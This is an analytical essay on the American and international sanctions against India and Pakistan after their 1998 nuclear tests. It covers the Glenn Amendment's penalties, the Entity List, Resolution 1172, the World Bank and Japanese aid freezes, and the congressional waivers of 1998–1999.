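Talbott gave three reasons for the sanctions in a speech that November. The law required them, they gave other states a reason not to test, and they kept faith with the many countries that could have built nuclear weapons and had chosen not to. The third reason was missing from the June aims, and a weak penalty serves it worst, because a government that gave up its own weapons programme would want those that did not to face a serious penalty. The official assessment set a much lower standard, which the sanctions could hardly have failed to meet. In the Department of Commerce's *India and Pakistan*, a chapter of its report to Congress on export controls, the commerce secretary determined that the sanctions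 had succeeded in expressing American displeasure.

### The order on bank loans that never came

The June plan included an executive order to stop American banks from lending to the Indian and Pakistani governments. Clinton never issued one.

The provision did not define "government". The Congressional Research Service describes it as a way to stop loans to Indian banks and trading companies as well as to ministries, because the Indian state owned many of those banks and companies. That reading would have shut American banks out of much of India's financial system, while a narrow reading that covered only direct loans to the two governments would have hurt India very little. By 22 May American banks were lobbying Washington for leniency. Press reports said they were then considering about $1.9 billion in loans to the Indian government and its companies.

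The Congressional Research Service reports that officials left the banks to decide for themselves what the law required of them until Clinton waived the ban in November. But Morrow and Carriere write that the Treasury eventually found an interpretation that exempted the banks altogether. They cite the political scientist Devesh Kapur, who thought that this had weakened the sanctions. In both accounts, the government did not enforce this sanction, one of the seven mandatory ones, through any rule of its own.

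### The Entity List

The Commerce Department put its export policy into regulations on 19 November 1998, six months after the tests and twelve days after the White House announced the waiver of most of the economic sanctions. The rule made the June policy on nuclear and missile goods a standing ban. It also added more than 200 Indian and nearly 100 Pakistani organisations to the department's Entity List. Exports to foreign organisations on this list need a special licence.

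Under the rule, exporters needed a licence to ship anything under the Commerce Department's jurisdiction to government agencies, state-linked companies and private firms with a part in nuclear or missile work. This included the large class of ordinary commercial goods that normally need no licence. For military bodies, exporters needed a licence for everything except those ordinary goods. Commerce would start from a presumption of refusal for both groups.

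The list was probably the most serious obstacle the sanctions created for Indian industry. Before the tests, the United States had licensed less than $10 million a year of the newly banned items. But the list included some of India's leading aerospace, electronics and manufacturing firms, which now needed permission for purchases that had never required it. According to the Department of Commerce, no other country imposed new dual-use controls, so these firms could often buy similar goods in Europe or Japan.

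The Glenn Amendment did not require the list. The Department of Commerce describes the entries as a supplement to the mandatory sanctions, and Grimmett traces them to a separate 1990 policy that lets the government control exports for weapons-related uses. Clinton's officials had therefore chosen to add the list while neglecting the bank ban that Congress had ordered. Relief from the Glenn Amendment would also not by itself remove any names from the list.

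### Automatic or discretionary penalties

The main argument for an automatic penalty is that other governments will believe the threat. Sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them, so a government that has failed to prevent a test has a strong incentive to spare its exporters, and anyone planning a test can work this out. Morrow and Carriere draw on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that a threat is convincing when the final decision is partly out of the threatener's hands. If the President can choose whether to punish a test, the other side may bet that he won't. For the same reason, Morrow and Carriere think only Congress should be able to grant a waiver, and only by passing a new law. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly holds that the mandatory laws of the 1970s made American threats more believable, because the United States had no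 record of carrying out such threats (CNAS 2019).

There is little evidence that the threat of sanctions deterred anyone. Rydell quotes a former Indian president, R. Venkataraman, who said that India had finished preparing for a test in 1983, when he was defence minister, but shelved it because of international pressure. The law had been mandatory for two years by then, but Venkataraman did not mention American sanctions, and "international pressure" could mean many things. Rydell also points out that only two countries broke the rule in its first 18 years as a mandatory law, though few others were close to testing.

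The case for equal treatment is stronger. In 1998 the Clinton administration was trying to build closer relations with India, and it had begun a "strategic dialogue" with both countries the previous year. A President free to choose the penalty would have had good diplomatic reasons to treat India, a large democracy with a growing market, more leniently. But India received the same penalty as Pakistan, on the same timetable. Glenn's 1981 proposal had likewise applied one mandatory rule to both countries.

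Albright objected that such a law is "all sticks and no carrot" and leaves diplomats with nothing to trade. Rydell replies that it was quite flexible in practice, with its delay, its exemptions and its loose export rules. The IMF's loans to Pakistan are another example of this flexibility. The law obliged the United States to oppose them, but in July officials announced that it would not block negotiations. Grimmett reports that the United States planned to abstain in the final vote, while the Congressional Research Service quotes a Treasury official who said it would vote against, knowing that other members could approve the loan. Rydell also argues that flexibility had already failed with Pakistan, which made its greatest nuclear advances while waivers kept American aid flowing.

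Rydell is right that officials had room to soften the penalty, but this gave them little to bargain with. When the Treasury treated the banks leniently or Washington let the IMF talks go ahead, officials had to present the decision as a correct reading of the law, so they could hardly offer it to India or Pakistan in exchange for a nuclear concession. The Pakistani waivers of the 1980s are also weak evidence against sanctions relief in general, since Reagan granted them without insisting that Pakistan keep its promises.

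Much of the dispute comes from treating the start and end of a penalty as one decision. Schelling's argument applies mainly to the start, when any discretion invites the offender to gamble on avoiding the penalty. Once the penalty is in force, the offender also has to believe that good conduct will end it. CNAS sees the larger American failure of recent decades at this later stage, because Washington kept punishing adversaries that had limited their nuclear programmes. Congress could have required sanctions within days of a test and also listed the steps that would lift them, much as it did for financiers of proliferation in the same act. Morrow and Carriere would object that a country planning a test would count on early relief and discount the threat, and a loosely written list would justify their worry. But the existing law did not prevent early relief either, because it left the terms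 to whatever majority Congress could assemble, and the first one formed over wheat sales.

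## The Security Council, the G8 and Japan

The Glenn Amendment obliged the United States to oppose international loans to India and Pakistan, but with less than 18 percent of the votes in the World Bank and the IMF, it could not stop a loan alone. Other governments gave it only part of the support it wanted. The UN Security Council condemned the tests unanimously but imposed no economic penalty. The G8, made up of seven rich democracies (the G7) and Russia, agreed to postpone some international loans. Japan froze far more aid than any other country and kept the freeze until October 2001.

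### Resolution 1172

The foreign ministers of the Security Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) met in Geneva on 4 June 1998, a week after Pakistan's first nuclear tests. In a statement included in the United Nations' *Joint Communique on Indian and Pakistani Nuclear Tests* (1998), they called on both countries to stop testing and join the test ban. On 6 June all fifteen Council members voted for Resolution 1172, which endorsed the statement. Japan, Sweden, Costa Rica and Slovenia had sponsored the resolution.

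The United Nations (1998) summary of the meeting includes the full text. The Council's only demand was that India and Pakistan refrain from further tests. In weaker language, it called upon them to stop developing nuclear weapons and missiles that could carry them, to deploy no nuclear weapons, and to stop producing fissile material for such weapons. It urged both to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty "without delay and without conditions", and to resume talks on their disputes, including Kashmir. They could have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only as non-nuclear-weapon states, which would have meant giving up their weapons, so the Council was asking for much more than the State Department did twelve days later.

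The Council did not back these requests by invoking Chapter VII of the UN Charter, under which it can order sanctions that bind every member state. It declared only its "readiness to consider further how best to ensure the implementation" of the resolution. An earlier draft was a little stronger. According to IPS's *India, Pakistan Make Strange Bedfellows* (1998), a news agency report from the day before the vote, the draft declared the Council's readiness "to consider further measures" if the two countries did too little. By the time of the vote, the sponsors had dropped the word "measures", which the Charter uses for sanctions.

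Russia's opposition was probably enough to rule out sanctions, because it could veto any resolution. Its ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, told the Council that economic sanctions on the two countries were unjustified "on humanitarian and other grounds". China, an ally of Pakistan, reportedly objected even to a clause that encouraged countries "to cease to supply" equipment useful for nuclear weapons. That wording implied that some country was supplying it, as other governments had accused China of doing. The final text encouraged all states to "prevent" such exports, which did not imply that any were taking place.

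Washington would have struggled to win over the smaller members too. Indian and Pakistani diplomats lobbied through the Non-Aligned Movement and the Organisation of the Islamic Conference, and Bahrain, Gabon, Gambia and Kenya declined to sponsor the resolution. Many diplomats were tired of sanctions after the long embargoes on Iraq and Libya. One African diplomat, speaking anonymously, told IPS that any sanctions should apply to every country that kept nuclear weapons. Gambia's representative made a similar complaint in the Council chamber, calling separate rules for different states "unhelpful and untenable".

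Pakistan's ambassador, Ahmad Kamal, objected that "treaty provisions cannot be enforced on non-parties", in a statement reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *India & Pakistan Nuclear Tests* (1998). This was a fair point about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the Council's powers under Chapter VII do not depend on which treaties a state has signed. The Council never used those powers against India or Pakistan, so it never had to decide whether a test by a state outside the treaty would justify them.

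Both governments rejected most of the resolution at once. Vajpayee told the Indian parliament on 8 June that the call for no more tests was "redundant", because India had already declared a moratorium, and that the call to stop its nuclear and missile programmes was "unacceptable". Kamal said that non-proliferation was "no longer an issue in South Asia". Neither country has joined either treaty, but both have refrained from further tests, as the Council demanded.

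### The lending freeze and its arithmetic

The World Bank began holding back loans before the G8 had agreed on anything. On 26 May it postponed $865 million in loans to India after several of its 24 executive directors, who represent the member governments, asked for a delay. Bank officials would not name the countries behind the request, but IPS's *World Bank Postpones India Loans* (1998) reports that the United States, Japan and Canada had led the drive for sanctions at the G8 summit in Birmingham earlier that month.

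The G8 foreign ministers met in London on 12 June. In their statement, which appears in the G7 Information Centre's *G8 Foreign Ministers Communiqué on Indian and Pakistani Nuclear Tests* (1998), they said that they did not wish to punish ordinary people and would not oppose loans for basic human needs. They agreed to "work for a postponement" of other loans from the World Bank and similar institutions, and warned that any other country that tested would be treated the same way. They listed steps that India and Pakistan should take, including signing the test ban, but did not say which would end the freeze on loans.

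The United States had wanted stronger measures. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, Russia and other members argued that broader sanctions would isolate the two countries and hurt civilians. On national penalties, the ministers agreed only that "all countries should act as they see fit".

The table shows why the United States needed so many partners. It uses the voting shares given by Morrow and Carriere, which were similar in the World Bank and the IMF, and assumes that every member votes.

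| Countries opposing a loan | Share of votes | Further votes needed to reach half |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | Under 18% | Over 32 points |
| All of the G7 | About 45% | About 5 points |
| G7 without the United States | About 27% | About 23 points |

Even a united G7 could lose a vote, so it needed the support of others, such as the Nordic countries. In practice, the boards of both institutions avoid formal votes. Their managers consult the member governments and do not present a loan if those with a majority of the votes oppose it. The coalition therefore only had to convince the managers that it would win a vote, which it could do while the United States and its partners held together.

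By 18 June the freeze had postponed $1.17 billion in lending to India, according to a State Department figure in Grimmett. That month the Indian newspaper Business Standard published a list of pending World Bank loans that included $450 million for the national power grid, $300 million for roads in Gujarat, $275 million for highways in Haryana and $130 million for renewable energy. These four loans total $1.155 billion, so they probably made up nearly all of the postponed lending. The board had also deferred a health project in Orissa, although the G8 then decided to allow lending for health.

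### The exception for Pakistan

Pakistan depended on the IMF far more than India did. In October 1997 it had agreed on an economic reform programme backed by $1.56 billion of IMF credit, of which $1.2 billion had not yet been paid out in April 1998. After the tests, the United States and its partners blocked the rest, along with a related World Bank loan. On 10 July a Pakistani newspaper quoted Paul Chabrier, the IMF's director for the Middle East, as saying that the G8 had the final say over the money.

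Eleven days later, American officials dropped their opposition to new IMF talks with Pakistan. They planned to abstain in the final vote, and regarded this as meeting their legal duty to oppose the loan. Even a vote against it would have made little difference, because the United States could not block the loan without its partners. The exception it made was to stop organising those partners against the loan.

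Even after the announcement, Morrow and Carriere write, IMF officials could not begin to renegotiate with Pakistan until the White House announced its waiver in November. In the meantime the dispute also held up money from lenders outside the G8. The Islamic Development Bank had been arranging a $1.5 billion rescue package from Arab banks, but it made the package conditional on an improvement in Pakistan's relations with Washington and the IMF. By 10 September the bank could offer only $200 million of its own.

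Clinton's waiver of 1 December then allowed the United States to support international loans to Pakistan, but only those that backed its IMF programme. He granted no matching waiver for India, most likely because Pakistan was close to running out of foreign currency and India was not. Pakistan needed money within months, so the freeze gave the coalition more leverage over it than over India. But Washington was also less willing to keep up the freeze on Pakistan, because no government wanted to cause the collapse of a state that had just tested nuclear weapons.

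### How World Bank lending to India resumed

The World Bank continued to lend to India for basic human needs, and its freeze on other lending ended gradually. On 18 February 1999 the board approved $210 million for the power sector of Andhra Pradesh, a state in southern India. Aslam (1999) reports in *World Bank OK's Power Loan for India* that the United States said it would neither support nor oppose the loan, the approach it had planned for Pakistan's IMF loan. The other six G7 members had only about 27 percent of the votes and could not have blocked the loan unless many other countries had joined them.

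American officials had received assurances that India would sign the test ban by September 1999. *India power loan cleared* (1999), by the Bretton Woods Project, a British group that monitors the World Bank and the IMF, also gives these assurances as the reason for the change. India did not sign. The United States had given up a restriction in exchange for a promise, and it could not easily restore the restriction once other governments had started approving loans.

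James Wolfensohn, the World Bank's president, gave a different explanation. According to the Indian news site Rediff, he said in April that the Bank had regarded the power project as a basic human need. But the Indian finance ministry listed the loan among those outside that category in an answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament. The ministry's classification is more convincing, because the loan was meant to help privatise a state electricity board and the US Treasury's examples of basic human needs in June 1998 had not included electricity.

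India's finance minister, Yashwant Sinha, argued that if employment was a basic human need, roads and electricity should qualify too, because they create jobs. Rediff quoted him in April 2000 as calling the whole division an "artificial distinction". He had a point, since clinics need power and roads, but a category broad enough to include power stations and highways would have exempted almost all the lending that the G8 had postponed.

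The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to private companies, also returned to India during 1999. Murthy (1999), in *World Bank to liberalise lending*, wrote in September that it was resuming lending after a 16-month suspension. The finance ministry's list, however, includes loans approved for a coal company in February and for two manufacturers in March and April. The general suspension may have ended in September, with these earlier loans as exceptions.

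In late April 2000 the World Bank's board approved two loans for reform of government finances and the power sector in Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state. Rediff reports that the United States voted against some of the new loans to India that month because of the sanctions, but was outvoted. By then India expected about $1.6 billion in new Bank commitments for the fiscal year, not far below its usual level of up to $2 billion.

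Some of the postponed projects were delayed much longer. In mid-2000 the finance ministry told the Lok Sabha that the Bank's managers had held back four highway and power projects negotiated before the tests. The board had approved one of them, for renewable energy, in June 2000, but had not yet approved the other three. The four are probably the same four large projects on the Business Standard list. If so, most of the money originally frozen was held back for at least two years, although the Bank was by then approving new projects of the same kind.

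The Asian Development Bank never formally suspended a loan, because its charter does not allow it to do so over nuclear tests. Some directors withheld support for projects that did not meet basic human needs, but Sinha told the Lok Sabha that the bank had approved loans to India since the tests.

### Japan's freeze and the smaller donors

Japan was the most important of the donors that froze aid to India. It acted under its aid charter, a policy document that sets principles for development assistance, rather than under a law like the Glenn Amendment. On 13 May 1998 it froze grants for new projects in India, except for emergency, humanitarian and small local projects, and withdrew its offer to host a meeting of India's donors in Tokyo. It left the much larger question of yen loans open until it saw what India did next. India announced two more explosions the same day, and on 14 May Japan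 froze loans for new projects and called its ambassador home. Japan's statements are in the IAEA's *Communication of 15 May 1998 received from the Permanent Mission of Japan* (1998). Japan applied similar measures to Pakistan after its tests.

The table gives the amounts that Morrow and Carriere report for Japan and the five other donors they name. In all, 14 countries suspended aid.

| Donor | India | Pakistan |
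|---|---|---|
| Japan | $1.2 billion in loans, $30 million in grants | $231 million in loans, about $55 million in grants |
| Germany | $168 million | No figure given |
| Sweden | $119 million | No figure given |
| Denmark | $28 million | No figure given |
| Canada | $9.8 million | No figure given |
| Australia | $2.6 million | A planned increase of $2.5 million cancelled |

Japan's cuts to India were nearly four times as large as those of the other five donors combined, and about 24 times the $51 million of American aid that India lost. The freeze covered new commitments, so projects already under way still received money. Some smaller donors made exceptions. The Indian government told the Lok Sabha that Sweden had partially lifted its ban to pay for rural water supply and a school programme in Rajasthan.

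France, Russia and Britain declined to go further than the lending freeze. Britain spoke for the European Union in the Security Council and urged India and Pakistan to sign the test ban, but announced no economic penalties. French and Russian arms companies were reportedly eager to replace the American suppliers that India had lost. No other country copied the US controls on dual-use goods. Japan promised only to maintain its existing strict controls, and the G8 ministers said they would go on applying their "respective policies".

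Japan's conditions for lifting its sanctions became less demanding. In May 1998 it told India to stop developing nuclear weapons and to sign both treaties. By September, Foreign Minister Masahiko Komura was asking the two countries' ambassadors for a signature on the test ban and a clear commitment not to spread nuclear technology, according to The Japan Times' *Pakistan, India chided over nuclear tests* (1998). Pakistan's ambassador asked him to ease the sanctions, but Japan kept them in place for three more years.

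Japan lifted its sanctions on 26 October 2001, 34 days after Bush's waiver, although neither country had signed the test ban. In its statement, published in "The World and Japan" Database's *Announcement by the Chief Cabinet Secretary on Discontinuation of Measures* (2001), the government credited Japan's pressure with both countries' moratoria on testing and their promises of strict export controls. It also cited the fight against terrorism, in which it wanted Pakistan to remain stable and India to play a larger part. The chief cabinet secretary, Yasuo Fukuda, emphasized terrorism, saying that Pakistan's "stability and cooperation are extremely important", in remarks carried by the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 26 October, 2001* (2001).

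Japan's nuclear reasons for lifting its measures do not explain the timing. India had already claimed a testing moratorium and strict export controls in its June 1998 replies to the Security Council and the G8. If those commitments had been enough for Japan, it could have lifted the measures on India that summer. The difference by October 2001 was the war in Afghanistan. Kakuchi (2001) reports in *After U.S., Tokyo Lifts Economic Sanctions* that critics saw the decision as a sign of American influence on Japanese foreign policy. Japan had also agreed to reschedule more than $500 million of debt.

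At a press conference that day, a reporter asked whether lifting the sanctions would jeopardise Japan's aim of getting the test ban signed. The ministry's spokesman answered, "We strongly hope that this will not jeopardize our position" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Press Conference 26 October 2001*, 2001). Japan also said it would consider restoring the measures if the nuclear situation deteriorated. This was a weaker commitment than a snapback, which would have restored them if either country tested again.

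### Which member left first

The United States, which had pushed hardest for sanctions, was the first member of the coalition to retreat. Russia had never supported more than the lending freeze, so it had little to reverse. Washington stopped opposing IMF talks with Pakistan in July 1998, waived most of its own economic sanctions that November and stopped blocking World Bank loans to India in February 1999. Its reasons included the danger of a Pakistani default, India's assurances on the test ban and pressure from American farmers and exporters. Such commercial pressure mattered more in Washington than elsewhere because the American sanctions covered trade credit, bank loans and exports, while most other governments had only suspended aid.

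The coalition was most united on postponing infrastructure loans, where members only had to leave projects waiting and no government had to take the blame for refusing them. It was much less united on measures that would have lost its members business, such as restrictions on arms sales or dual-use exports.

Japan's record counts against the argument that only an automatic penalty is credible. Japan was free to do nothing, yet it acted on the same day as Clinton, froze far more aid and kept the freeze for nearly three years after the White House announced its first broad waiver. It had unusual reasons to be firm, since it was the only country to have suffered nuclear attack and had fewer security interests in South Asia than the United States. Its security interests there grew after September 2001, and the freeze ended within weeks.

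## How Congress undid the sanctions, 1998–2000

At first only Congress could end the sanctions on India and Pakistan, but three laws it passed between July 1998 and October 1999 let the President waive them without a time limit. Members of Congress had doubts about the sanctions within a week of Pakistan's tests. According to Hathaway, Senator Richard Lugar wrote to his colleagues on 4 June 1998 that the threat of sanctions had deterred neither country, and that sanctions could destabilise a Pakistan that now had nuclear weapons. On 26 June the Senate created an 18-member task force under Mitch McConnell, a Republican, and Joseph Biden, a Democrat. Its main job, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Wrestles With South Asia Sanctions* (1998), was to work out what to do about the South Asian sanctions.

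Even Glenn, who wrote the law, wanted to change it. He told the Senate on 6 July that his sanctions "did fail in their primary purpose", which was to prevent a test (Glenn 1998). He thought such threats had worked against Taiwan and South Korea because both depended heavily on the United States. He now believed that sanctions elsewhere worked only with other countries' support. His new bill would have let a President delay any mandatory sanction for 45 days plus 15 days of session while he sought that support and reported to Congress on costs and benefits. If the President then advised against the sanction, both chambers would consider his advice under rules that kept senators from blocking a vote with unlimited debate. Sanctions that took effect would come up for review after two years and every year after that.

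Under Glenn's scheme, the sanctions on India and Pakistan would have come up for their first review in May 2000. By then Congress had given the President a permanent waiver.

### The wheat tender of July 1998

Pakistan was the largest foreign buyer of American white wheat, most of which grows in the Pacific Northwest. It planned to buy about 350,000 tons through competitive bidding that closed on 15 July. American sellers needed credit guarantees from the Department of Agriculture to compete, but the Justice Department had reportedly concluded that the Glenn Amendment prohibited those guarantees. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon warned in early July that farmers were "six days away from a disaster".

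In a single day, 9 July, the Senate introduced, amended and passed a bill to exempt farm credit from the sanctions, voting 98 to 0 without the usual committee review. The bill's text, *To amend the Arms Export Control Act, and for other purposes* (U.S. Senate, 1998), lists 22 sponsors from both parties, many of them from farm states. The House approved a slightly different version by voice vote on 14 July, and the Senate accepted it the same day. Clinton signed it that night, and American farmers won the contract.

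U.S. Congress' *Agriculture Export Relief Act of 1998* (1998) permanently exempted government finance for medicines and medical equipment, as well as bank loans for buying fertiliser. It exempted Agriculture Department credit, which Congress had hurried to protect, only until 30 September 1999. McConnell had described the credit exemption as permanent when he introduced the bill, but the Senate later agreed to the time limit. The permanent exemptions changed the Glenn Amendment, so they also reduce the penalty for any other country that tests in future.

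Arguing for the bill in the debate transcribed in Roll Call's *Senate Floor* (1998), McConnell said that sanctions should "squeeze the targeted country, not the American farmer" and that cutting off wheat credit would not change any government's nuclear decisions. Representative Doug Bereuter added, in remarks carried by Rediff, that French, Australian and Canadian farmers would take over the market. They were probably right about wheat. If Pakistan could buy elsewhere on similar terms, Oregon would lose a sale and Pakistan would barely be affected. But the same reasoning applied to most of what the United States alone was withholding, including arms and machine parts, so Congress had no obvious reason to stop at wheat.

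The House's leading appropriators, Robert Livingston and David Obey, asked for a slower, more considered approach. Hathaway found that the House's main advocates of non-proliferation stayed away from the debate, and that members hardly mentioned the issue.

The Senate bill originally let the President waive other sanctions too, but its sponsors dropped that provision after Glenn threatened a filibuster. Three days earlier, he had complained that a determined minority of senators could keep sanctions in place for reasons unrelated to the original offence. His objection to the provision was consistent with his own bill, though, which had also refused the President "carte blanche" to waive sanctions.

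### The first Brownback amendment

The provision that Glenn had blocked returned within a week in an amendment by Sam Brownback, the Kansas Republican who chaired the Senate's subcommittee on South Asia. The Senate adopted it on 15 July. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, complained that the Senate had "rushed forward, willy nilly" without hearings, but did not block it. Glenn was away training for a space shuttle flight. One insider later told Hathaway that nobody had exactly planned the timing around his absence, but it was more than a happy coincidence.

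The amendment became law on 21 October 1998 as part of a large spending bill. It let the President waive the Glenn, Symington and Pressler sanctions on India and Pakistan for up to one year, after consulting four congressional committees. He could not waive the bans on arms sales, military financing and sensitive dual-use exports.

Outside Congress, supporters of a waiver wanted the President to be able to adjust the pressure on India and Pakistan. Richard Haass and Morton Halperin, who had both served on the National Security Council staff, chaired a task force on South Asia that summer. In *Our Misguided South Asia Nuclear Policy* (Brookings, 1998), they criticised a "light-switch approach" in which the American reaction was automatic. They wanted Congress to grant a broad waiver, and the President to use it to remove most sanctions as the two countries took steps to limit their nuclear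 programmes. Only the controls on nuclear and missile technology would stay.

Haass and Halperin also answered the concern that relief would encourage other states to test. They argued that India and Pakistan would be worse off anyway because of the expense of an arsenal, lost foreign investment and, in India's case, a longer wait for a permanent seat on the Security Council. This is the weakest part of their argument, because both governments could foresee most of those consequences before May 1998 and tested regardless. The same consequences were therefore unlikely to deter a third country that wanted a bomb just as much.

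Clinton announced his first waivers on 7 November, citing both countries' commitments on further testing, and signed them on 1 December. The waivers restored military training, trade promotion, government export finance and investment insurance, and ended the ban on American bank loans to the two governments.

Congress raised no objection, and Clinton then settled the dispute over the 28 undelivered F-16s. According to Hathaway, he agreed to pay Pakistan $325 million in cash and $140 million in goods, a little over three-quarters of the roughly $600 million that Pakistan had reportedly paid. About seven months after its tests, Pakistan had received a settlement like the one the press had mentioned in May as a possible reward for not testing, although it got compensation instead of the aircraft. Members of Congress who had once refused to release the planes accepted the payment almost without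 dissent.

### Permanent authority in 1999

Clinton's waivers were due to expire on 21 October 1999, so Congress had to act again or let the sanctions return. The Senate passed a relief provision on 8 June 1999 and another version on 28 July as part of the defence spending bill. The House passed its own relief bills on 15 June and 21 July.

Most of these votes took place while India and Pakistan were fighting in Kargil, a mountainous part of Indian-held Kashmir that Pakistani forces had infiltrated. The fighting revived fears of a full-scale war between two nuclear-armed states, but it did not stop the legislation. Both countries had also tested missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and Hathaway writes that Congress largely ignored the tests. In mid-year India published a draft nuclear doctrine that envisioned launching nuclear weapons from land, sea and air. The Clinton administration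 condemned it, but Representative Frank Pallone, the founder of the House's India caucus, praised India for its openness.

On 11 October 1999, House and Senate negotiators agreed on the final defence bill, which included the second Brownback amendment. On 12 October the Pakistani army overthrew Nawaz Sharif's government. The House passed the bill on 13 October and the Senate on 14 October. Only one member of Congress spoke on the floor that week to question lifting sanctions on Pakistan.

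This silence is partly defensible. The Glenn Amendment punishes nuclear tests and transfers, and few members would have voted down a defence budget of more than $250 billion over one provision. A separate law also cut off most aid to any country whose army removed an elected government. These reasons do not justify the silence about the missile tests or India's draft doctrine, because Washington had specifically asked both countries not to test missiles or deploy nuclear weapons.

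The new law, signed on 25 October, let the President waive all the Glenn, Symington and Pressler sanctions on both countries with no time limit. To waive the bans on arms sales, military financing and sensitive exports, he first had to certify that keeping them was not in the national security interest. An earlier draft would have suspended the sanctions for five years without giving him a choice. In a non-binding passage, Congress also said that the export controls on nearly 300 Indian and Pakistani organisations were too broad and should cover only those that directly and materially helped weapons or missile programmes.

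Hathaway points out that 17 months after its tests, Pakistan was in a better position under American non-proliferation law than at any time since 1990. But the improvement was only in what the President could do for Pakistan, and Clinton used that authority sparingly. His waiver of 27 October restored almost everything for India and very little for Pakistan. The table compares this waiver with the 1998 one, using the lists in Grimmett.

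| Measure | India, December 1998 | Pakistan, December 1998 | India, October 1999 | Pakistan, October 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American bank loans to the government | Waived | Waived | Waived | Waived |
| Agriculture Department credit | Already exempt | Already exempt | Waived | Waived |
| Government export finance and investment insurance | Waived | Waived | Waived | Not waived |
| Trade and Development Agency programmes | Waived | Waived | Waived | Not waived |
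| Military training | Waived | Waived | Waived | Not waived |
| American opposition to international loans | Not waived | Waived for loans supporting the IMF programme | Not waived | Not waived |

The coup therefore did not slow Congress, but because of it Pakistan lost several kinds of relief that it had for most of the previous year. India also received waivers for elephant, rhinoceros and tiger conservation funds. A later order, reproduced in JURIST's *Sanctions on India*, added four more Indian programmes, including ones for energy and financial reform.

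The earlier relief had been short-lived. The farm credit exemption had expired on 30 September and the 1998 waivers on 21 October, so some of the sanctions appear to have been back in force until Clinton signed the new waiver on 27 October.

In March 2000 the Commerce Department removed 51 Indian organizations from the Entity List, up to a quarter of those it had added in November 1998. Exporters of ordinary commercial goods to non-military organizations still on the list in either country could now expect approval instead of refusal. The department cited the statement in the 1999 law. The bans on arms sales and on nuclear and missile technology remained.

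### Who wanted relief

The best evidence of outside pressure concerns farmers. The index to the Congressional Record's *Agriculture Export Relief Act* (1998) lists letters in the Senate debate from the National Association of Wheat Growers and the association of state agriculture departments. FindLaw's *Congressional Sanctions Initiatives*, a legal memorandum, attributes the bill's speed to strong pressure from wheat farmers and to members from wheat states. It says many other sanctions reform measures had seen little action in Congress for months. The wheat bill took five days, which suggests the deadline and the farmers mattered more than any general change of mind about sanctions.

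Other companies had less urgent reasons to oppose the sanctions. India had been opening its economy since 1991, and American firms hoped to reach several hundred million middle-class consumers there. The U.S.-India Business Council and a similar body, the India Interest Group, lobbied members of Congress for sanctions relief, government credit and investment guarantees. Congressional experts on South Asia told researchers that business and farm groups were "key" to the July 1998 exemption, and the same groups supported both Brownback amendments. The December 1998 waivers restored the credit and investment insurance the business groups had asked for. Companies did not get everything they wanted, because the export controls outlasted the financial sanctions by almost three years.

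Indian Americans had been gaining political influence throughout the decade. Hathaway reports that their number grew from 387,000 in 1980 to 1,215,000 in 1997, and that they had a higher income per head than any other group in the country. They raised $4 million for political candidates in the 1992 elections and lived in nearly every congressional district. Pallone, whose New Jersey district had gained many Indian-American residents, founded the India caucus after those elections. By mid-1999 it had 115 members, more than a quarter of the House. It circulated talking points, found speakers for debates and told its members about upcoming votes on India.

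The caucus had been unable to protect India in May 1998. Many of its leading members said nothing after the tests, some privately proposed that the caucus condemn India, and the House minority leader, Richard Gephardt, cancelled a visit to the country. The caucus was more effective in 1999, when anger over the tests had faded and Congress was already moving towards sanctions relief.

Concern about China helped India too. After the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989, many members of Congress came to see China as the main threat to American interests, and some saw democratic India as a counterweight. In June 1999 Brownback told the U.S.-India Business Council that Clinton had rewarded China while "first ignoring, and now punishing" India.

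None of these last three pressures explains why Congress also relieved Pakistan. The Pakistani-American population was about a tenth the size of the Indian-American one, and Pakistan had no caucus. Many members associated Pakistan with Islamic extremism, the Taliban and possible nuclear help to Iran. In both 1998 and 1999, the administration steered the Brownback amendments through the Senate and then a joint committee of the two chambers. This avoided a separate House vote, in which the India caucus might have opposed relief for Pakistan. But the caucus was not uniformly hostile. Pallone proposed relief for both countries in *To terminate certain sanctions with respect to India and Pakistan* (U.S. House of Representatives, 1999), a bill he introduced in May 1999.

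Pakistan got relief mainly because of the wheat trade, fear that the country would collapse, and the administration's own wish to ease the sanctions. Officials worried that a bankrupt Pakistan might fall to extremists or sell nuclear technology abroad. The State Department had also never liked the Pressler Amendment and was glad to see it become optional.

The administration said it wanted bargaining power. On the day of the wheat vote, Clinton (1998), in *Statement on Senate Action on Legislation on Sanctions Against India and Pakistan*, asked Congress for "the broadest possible flexibility" in non-proliferation policy. In June 1999 Under Secretary of State Stuart Eizenstat asked for permanent authority to waive all the Glenn sanctions. The State Department preferred this to the five-year suspension because permanent authority would let it offer relief in talks with India and Pakistan.

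Letting Clinton waive the sanctions was a sensible answer to Albright's complaint in June 1998 that diplomats could offer nothing in return for good conduct. But a waiver is useful in bargaining only if the other side believes that the President might refuse it. Anyone in Delhi or Islamabad who followed Congress could see that it had voted for relief in July 1998, October 1998 and October 1999, each time without asking either country for a concession. Hathaway concludes that Congress was unwilling to hold out even for a signature on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty.

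### Why Congress passes sanctions it will not keep

At a 1998 hearing of the House International Relations Committee, one member remembered "nothing but praise" for Glenn's work when Congress enacted the 1994 law. Four years later the Senate voted without dissent to weaken it. Hathaway explains the contradiction by asking what sanctions laws do for legislators, and finds four answers:

- They give Congress a say in foreign policy, where the President holds most of the power. A blunt instrument is better than none.
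- They warn foreign governments. Few people in 1985 expected the Pressler Amendment ever to take effect.
- They force the hand of a President whom Congress does not trust to make an issue a priority.
- They let members look tough. If the law includes a waiver, the President takes the blame for imposing the sanctions and for the damage they do.

Most of these benefits come when a sanctions law passes, while the costs come later and only if a country violates it. Wheat farmers had no reason to fight the 1994 act, since no test had triggered it and no sales were at risk. Hathaway expected the cycle to continue. In the same month that Clinton sanctioned India and Pakistan, the House passed a religious freedom bill that by some estimates could have led to sanctions on as many as 75 countries.

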